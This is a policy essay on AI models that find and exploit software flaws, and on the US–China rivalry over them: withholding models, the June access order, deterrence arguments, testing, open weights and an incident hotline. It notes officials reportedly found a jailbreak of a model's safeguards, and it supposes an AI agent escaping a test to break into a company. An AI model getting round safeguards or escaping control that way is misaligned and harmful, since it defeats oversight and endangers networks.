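Every country that OpenAI or Free Press Journal names is an American ally or partner. Anthropic, however, says it chooses members by how many people an attack on their code could harm. Several Chinese companies would easily pass that test, since Tencent's WeChat alone has more than a billion users. Either these companies have not applied, or they fail the security requirements, or nationality matters more than the announcement indicates.

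Reports that Chinese organisations asked for access to Mythos and that Anthropic refused would fit the last explanation. Anthropic's June announcement doesn't mention any rejected applicants, so it can't confirm the reports. A refusal would be understandable, because China's reporting rules would cover any flaw that a Chinese maker found with Mythos.

Chinese companies can still benefit from programmes that exclude them. If a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in Linux, server operators in Shanghai can install the same patch as those in Chicago. An American agency that had been using the flaw against Chinese targets would lose it, and Chinese hackers could study the patch to attack Americans who hadn't updated.

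Chinese searches for flaws also affect users outside China. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Chinese universities and security companies, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and Qi An Xin. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), these partners found flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. Axios adds projects from VMware and Apache, which companies worldwide use to run their servers. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai was keeping most of the flaws secret while it notified the affected projects. If the finders tell the software makers, Western users get safer software from a programme that no Western government runs, but if some finders tell only the Chinese state, the search makes those users less safe.

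Limiting membership to allies also leaves gaps in the allies' own defences. Chinese-made phones, cameras and network equipment are common in Europe and Asia, and their makers have to find the flaws in them without Mythos. An attacker who gets into one of these devices can use it to reach other machines on the same network, including those running software that a Glasswing member has patched.

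## Does withholding a model slow foreign rivals, and what could governments do instead?

Withholding Mythos Preview probably slowed Chinese developers very little. Chinese companies and state laboratories had worked on automated hacking long before Anthropic announced the model. Z.ai then matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about as quickly as it had matched an earlier Claude model that anyone could buy. There is also little evidence that American secrecy made China work faster, though a prominent Chinese executive has argued that it should.

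Governments could instead test models before release, restrict open weights, pay for better defences or make agreements with each other. Of these, only better defences help regardless of who built the attacker's model.

### What withholding keeps from a rival

A developer without access to a model can't train on its answers or use it for other work, such as building practice environments like the ones Z.ai used to train GLM-5.3.

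A developer that withholds a model still tells its rivals that such a model is possible. Anthropic's April report showed that a language model could write serious exploits, that the ability had come from general progress in coding, and roughly what a large search for flaws cost. A rival deciding how to use its computing power could learn a lot from that without seeing any of the model's output.

The release dates allow a rough check on how long withholding a model delayed rivals. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 on general sale on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai matched it at hacking 131 days later with GLM-5.2. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and Z.ai matched it at writing exploits after 140 days, only nine days longer.

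Two cases can't settle the matter, and they rest on different tests. Mythos Preview was also a bigger leap than Opus 4.6, so a rival should have needed longer to match it even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. If withholding did delay Z.ai by several months, something else must have sped it up by about as much. The cause could have been better training methods or the reaction that critics of withholding predict.

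### Zhou Hongyi's case for a Chinese equivalent

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, made the best-known argument for such a reaction when he presented his company's flaw-finding system in June. In The Decoder's translation, he compared Mythos's abilities to nuclear weapons, said nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war because they deterred each other, and concluded that China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability".

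He also warned of "one-sided transparency", in which the United States scans Chinese systems for flaws while China can't do the same. He said China couldn't wait for its models to catch up before looking for flaws. In the meantime, 360 combines weaker models with human expertise and automated tools.

Zhou's worry isn't unreasonable, although he sells security products and a national emergency is good for his business. The roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview included the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026), and nobody in Beijing could check what American agencies did with it.

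Scholars of international relations call this kind of situation a security dilemma. Each side does something it considers defensive, and the other side sees a threat:

1. An American company gives its best hacking model only to trusted defenders.
2. The same model could find flaws in Chinese systems, and China can't tell whether anyone is using it that way.
3. Chinese companies build a similar model to protect themselves.
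4. American officials see the Chinese model and conclude that their own companies must stay ahead.

American officials already argue this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump and his officials have repeatedly cited the danger of Chinese dominance when arguing for fewer rules on AI.

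### The June order

Zhou's main example came from the United States. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the model's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

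Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the most significant step the government had taken to restrict access to advanced models. Earlier export controls had mostly covered chips and the tools for making AI. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that works only in some cases. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

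Both sides had other interests. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing the month before. The government was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the government had responded by putting Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the order was about hacking.

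Fable 5 was still offline on 1 July, so the suspension lasted at least 19 days. It had probably ended by mid-August, when Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Fable 5 on its own coding benchmark.

Zhou called Fable 5 a "civilian, neutered version of Mythos" and said the United States wanted an "absolute monopoly" on Mythos's full abilities. He was right that officials feared users would unlock them. But the order also shut out American customers and the citizens of allied countries, which suggests haste more than a plan to keep the technology from China.

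The order's clearest benefit to Chinese developers was commercial. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the shutdown raised doubts about relying on American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers the next day, which was good timing, though it can't have built the model in response. Mint reports that GLM-5.2 soon ranked among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. However, its low price would have attracted users anyway.

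### Did Chinese work speed up?

Chinese work on automated hacking began well before Mythos. In 2017, the government started contests for software that finds and exploits flaws. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Tencent described a platform that had found 33 zero-days, so it must have built the platform earlier. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released that same spring, beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's private hacking test.

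It is harder to judge whether the pace changed afterwards. AISI estimates that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed the best closed models by six to ten months at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in late April 2026, was only five months behind on AISI's short tasks. DeepSeek could not have trained it in response to Mythos in under three weeks, so the lag on those tasks had already shortened before anyone could react.

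CAISI then put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind the frontier. If Mythos had made Chinese developers work much harder, GLM-5.3 should have come closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 did. But American developers were also moving quickly, so Z.ai may have sped up just enough to keep the gap from growing.

The best evidence for a reaction is GLM-5.3's jump in exploit writing. Z.ai deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks in the months after Anthropic's announcement, and its score on ExploitBench more than doubled. But Z.ai also had a commercial reason to do this, because such training may make a model better at programming. Knowing when Z.ai started building those tasks would help settle whether it was reacting to the announcement, as would records of new state funding for such work after April.

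### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A software flaw lasts only until somebody patches it, and a government that demonstrates an attack to make its threat believable shows the other side what to fix. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, stays usable for decades, and a government can prove it has one without losing it.

The United States and China also use much of the same software. Suppose each knows 100 exploitable flaws, 40 of them shared (invented figures). If the United States reports all of its flaws to the software makers, China loses the use of those 40 once users install the patches. This differs from nuclear disarmament, where scrapping American warheads would not remove any Chinese ones.

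Deterrence also requires knowing whom to retaliate against, and neither Dream nor Taiwan's government named the group behind July's attack on Taiwan. A Chinese model as good as Mythos would not deter a criminal who has downloaded GLM-5.3.

Zhou could reply that the weapon is the model rather than any single flaw, since the model remains useful after a flaw is patched and can look for the next one. This is a stronger argument, but the model still becomes less effective as a weapon if the other side uses an equally good one to find and fix flaws in its own code. China's best protection against Mythos may therefore be to patch Chinese systems first. 360 seems to see some value in this too, since it presented a second tool, Yitianzhen, that automates defence.

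Patching also makes the security dilemma less severe than it is with nuclear weapons, because a country can make itself much safer without threatening anyone. But it can't easily prove that it isn't keeping other flaws secret.

### Testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the order a sharp change of policy.

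On 10 June, Anthropic called for more government oversight, including the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Two days later, the government used a blunt version of that power on Anthropic's own models, and the company complained that the action did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

Anthropic's position is consistent, since one can support a power and object to how officials use it. But the episode shows that a testing law would have to specify what evidence justifies a block, who judges that evidence and how a developer can appeal. A rule that recalled a model over any known way to bypass its safeguards would probably leave few models on the market.

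Officials have also influenced releases informally. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. If the sources are right, developers face something close to a licensing system, with similar delays, but they can't easily predict decisions because the criteria aren't published.

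Opponents say that government tests slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. A thirty-day test takes up about a quarter of a four-month lag, so defenders lose significant time if nobody can use the model in the meantime. They lose much less if vetted organisations get access during the test, because they can start looking for flaws on the first day.

A bigger problem is that American rules apply only to companies under American jurisdiction. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had released GLM-5.2's weights 22 days before CAISI published its assessment of the model. China could do more by adding an exploit-writing test to its compulsory filing, which would cover the models that American defenders worry about most.

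A test can also miss what a model can do. If officials used faulty settings, as Japan's AI Safety Institute first did with GLM-5.3, they could approve a dangerous model.

### Limits on open weights

In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned about open models the same month.

The case for limits is that nobody can recall published weights or monitor how people use them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the privacy this gives users matters more than a model's peak ability. Cybercrime is an economy of people who break into networks, sell access and move money, and few of them are held up by a single task. A fairly good model that helps with all of those tasks, on a machine no provider can monitor, could therefore help criminals more than a brilliant one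 they can't use.

The law could ban publishing models above some level of hacking ability, require a delay before publication, or make websites and cloud companies screen for dangerous models. An American law could bind American developers and hosts, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing its model files on a server in China. If only American developers obeyed it, the best open models would be even more likely to be Chinese.

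Post-training would also make any threshold easy to get around. GLM-5.2 never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench, so a threshold based on that ability would have allowed it. Another group with enough money and expertise could then have trained it into something like GLM-5.3.

Some American politicians want to restrict the use of Chinese models instead. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

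The chairmen's report addresses the risk of depending on Chinese software, which is a separate problem from hackers using it. A ban on using GLM-5.3 wouldn't stop attackers from using it, but it could deprive defenders of a cheap tool. The chairmen themselves conclude that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance.

#### The case for open release

Openly released models are available to defenders whom no company has approved, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. They also let a country outside the American alliances protect its networks without US permission. After 12 June, even Anthropic's paying customers had reason to value a model that nobody could switch off. Defenders can depend on open weights because nobody can recall them, but this also makes them dangerous if criminals have them.

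Anyone can also study an open model, as Japan's AI Safety Institute and Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3. Outside researchers need the developer's permission to do much of this work on a closed model, and the developer decides which safeguards to lift.

Open models may even ease the security dilemma. Zhou complains that one country can see the other's flaws but not the reverse. If everyone has the same model, that advantage shrinks, and governments have less reason to fear what a rival is keeping secret. Open models also give a few companies and one government less power over who can defend themselves.

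Supporters add that attackers are already using existing models. Most known AI-assisted attacks used stolen passwords or known flaws, and investigators have traced several to Claude, a closed model. Axios noted in June that researchers can already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using it. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* makes a similar point about exploits, citing Kimi K3's weak results. It also argues that all users benefit when developers compete to release better weights.

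The evidence from Kimi K3 is out of date, because GLM-5.3 is much better at exploits. The rest of the case is strong for a model that trails the leading ones, since some defenders will already have had an equally good model for months. It would be much weaker for an open model that was better than every closed one, because defenders would not have had that time.

This suggests a rule based on the lag, under which a developer could publish weights once defenders have had an equally capable model for a set period, perhaps six months. Six months would be enough for a browser maker but not for the hospital in the earlier example, which needed 282 days. The rule would need the agreement of the Chinese government, or at least of the main Chinese developers.

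### Public money for defence

According to Lawfare's commentary, attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and governments should rely less on export bans and compulsory guardrails and more on securing public and private systems. The advantage is that patching a flaw protects a server equally well whether the attacker uses GLM-5.3, Claude or no AI at all.

Some of the work is cheap. At an assumed $300,000 a year per engineer, one week of help for each of the 680 open-source projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would cost:

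680/52 × $300,000 ≈ $3.9 million

Even four weeks for each project would cost only about $16 million. This is a very good use of public money because everyone who uses the software benefits. For the same reason, companies tend to underpay for this work, and each government may hope that another will pay.

Old equipment costs far more to protect. A hospital that can update its monitors only twice a year needs either spares, so that it can take some out of use without interrupting care, or new monitors that are easier to update. Public money can buy both, but probably not within four to seven months. Governments would therefore have to pay before they know which model will threaten the hospital, and some of the money would go to machines that nobody ever attacks.

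The US government has taken smaller steps. In July the White House launched an AI clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can help companies avoid duplicate reports and agree on priorities, but somebody still has to write and install the patches.

### Agreement with China

During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. By late June, an article in Chinese state media, *AI for good* (People's Daily, 2026), had accused American institutions and companies of smearing China's AI industry. Officials nevertheless held a first dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

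The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

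On 10 November, Bessent described the aims more fully, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, no one had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

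Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not describe them or give a date. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump was under pressure over growing technology outages at home and had replaced the White House cyber director. Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

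Neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times, in its report on Bessent's remarks, mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting may have counted as the November exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. Either way, the published results don't cover models that anyone can download and use for hacking.

The channel would be more useful for accidents, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, and employ technical staff to handle the alerts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the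 two countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI attack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

Deliberate attacks are harder to address this way, because a government using AI to break into the other's networks won't announce it on a hotline. Even after an accident, a government may not want to reveal which model escaped or which flaw the model used. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

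Advance notice of open releases might be a more realistic goal. Z.ai gave the public eleven days' notice of GLM-5.3's weights, so a promise of 60 days would give defenders much more time to prepare. Compliance would be easy to check because everyone can see when a developer publishes its files, whereas outsiders can't count the flaws a government keeps secret. Both countries would benefit, since a criminal with a downloaded model can attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago.

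China would probably want something in return, because its developers compete by releasing good models quickly and cheaply. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint harder to negotiate. American policy in November also gave China little reason to make concessions. Four days before Trump announced the joint guardrails, his administration tightened the rules on renting American chips abroad, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. On the day of the announcement, the House chairmen called for their ban.
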